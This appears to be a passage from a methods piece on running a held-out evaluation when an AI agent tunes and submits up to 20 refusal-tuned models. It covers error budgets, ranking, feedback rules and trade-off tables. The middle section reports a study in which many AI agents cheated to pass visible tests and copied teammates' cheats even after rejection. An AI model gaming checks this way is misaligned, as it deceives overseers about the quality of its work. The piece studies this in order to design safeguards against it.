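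Suppose the developer now gives the tuning to an AI agent, which may submit up to 20 models. The developer wants to reward the agent for models that refuse more of the harmful requests, but only if over-refusal is at most 5%, and allows a 5% chance of error across all the submissions. A separate evaluator holds part of the data.

| Requests | Number | Who sees them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, search | 400 | Agent | Estimating over-refusal during tuning |
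| Harmful, search | 500 | Agent | Tuning and ranking the models |
| Harmless, held out | 400 | Evaluator | Safety test |
| Harmful, held out | 500 | Evaluator | Scoring the approved model |

The protocol runs as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the developer fixes the limit, δ, the maximum of 20 submissions and the definition of a refusal. The developer then splits the requests at random, keeping near-duplicates on the same side.
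2. The agent tunes models using the search data only. It submits up to 20 and ranks them by how many harmful requests it expects each to refuse. It receives no test results in the meantime.
3. The evaluator runs the top-ranked model on the 400 held-out harmless requests, and people label the answers. Each submission has an error probability of 5%/20 = 0.25%, so the model passes with at most 8 refusals. If it fails, the evaluator moves on to the next model in the ranking.
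4. The evaluator approves the first model that passes and measures how many of the 500 held-out harmful requests it refuses. That percentage is the agent's score.
5. If no model passes, the result is No Solution Found. The developer keeps the current model, and the agent gets the current model's score.

People may need to label up to 8,000 of a model's answers, but they will usually need to label far fewer because they can stop at the ninth refusal. If the true refusal rate is 5%, the ninth refusal comes after about 180 answers on average.

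The agent's ranking saves labels and also avoids the winner's curse, which would inflate the score if the evaluator measured every passing model on the harmful requests and reported the best result. Because the ranking is fixed beforehand, the evaluator tests only one model on the 500 harmful requests. If that model scores 75%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, which the developer should also report, particularly when comparing agents.

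### Feedback and incentives

The cut-off stays at 8 refusals if the agent sees no results until the end, but drops to one if it learns each result and can continue after a pass. Announcing each result but ending the exercise at the first pass would also permit 8, but the agent could not improve on a success. Showing the agent the score on harmful requests after each submission would also reveal whether the model had passed, because only a passing model gets a score.

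The score for No Solution Found affects how cautious the agent will be. A score of zero would push the agent to submit very mild models, because any failure would lose it the entire score. Setting the score to that of the current model matches what the developer would actually lose from a failure.

Agents may also try to pass the check without doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated.

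The evaluator should therefore run the submitted models on its own machines, where the agent can't reach the held-out requests, their labels or the code that counts refusals. If several agents share notes, Vaid's results suggest that the developer should delete a rejected cheat from the shared record, since marking it as rejected may not stop other agents from copying it.

Using more agents does not remove errors they share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and that people may find these mistakes harder to spot than human ones. If all the agents misunderstand what counts as a harmless request, their agreement is no reason for confidence.

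### What the protocol gives up

Suppose the agent's 20 submissions are versions of one model, each slightly stricter than the last and refusing everything the milder versions refuse. The table uses the earlier invented curve, where the percentage of harmful requests missed is 50 divided by the over-refusal percentage. The figures are averages over repeated samples of 400 harmless requests and do not account for the gaps between neighbouring versions.

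| Rule for passing | Most refusals that pass | True over-refusal of the approved model | Harmful requests refused | Chance that the approved model breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 20 | 5.2% | 90% | 56% |
| Fixed sequence, mildest first | 12 | 3.2% | 83% | 3.6% |
| Protocol above, δ/20 each | 8 | 2.2% | 75% | 0.2% |

Under the point-estimate rule, the agent gets the highest score without cheating, but the model it delivers breaks the limit more than half the time.

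In this case the protocol is far more cautious than the developer asked for, because the 20 versions pass and fail on largely the same requests. Fixed-sequence testing is better here because it recovers eight points of performance while keeping the error below 5%.

The choice is harder for 20 models that the agent tuned in different ways. Their refusals overlap less, so the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 3.4% even with a cut-off of 8, and the correction is no longer wasteful. A fixed sequence would still be valid, but the agent should probably use one only if its search data show a clear order.

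The choice matters less with more held-out data. With 4,000 harmless requests instead of 400, the protocol would approve a model that refuses about 88% of harmful requests, one percentage point lower than with the fixed sequence.

If all 20 models fail, the developer may want the agent to try again. The safest course is then to draw new held-out requests, because the agent has learned how the models did on the old ones. The second round also needs its own share of δ, so a developer who expects several rounds should allow less than 5% for the first. With 2.5% for the first round, each of the 20 models gets 0.125%, and the cut-off falls from 8 refusals to 7.
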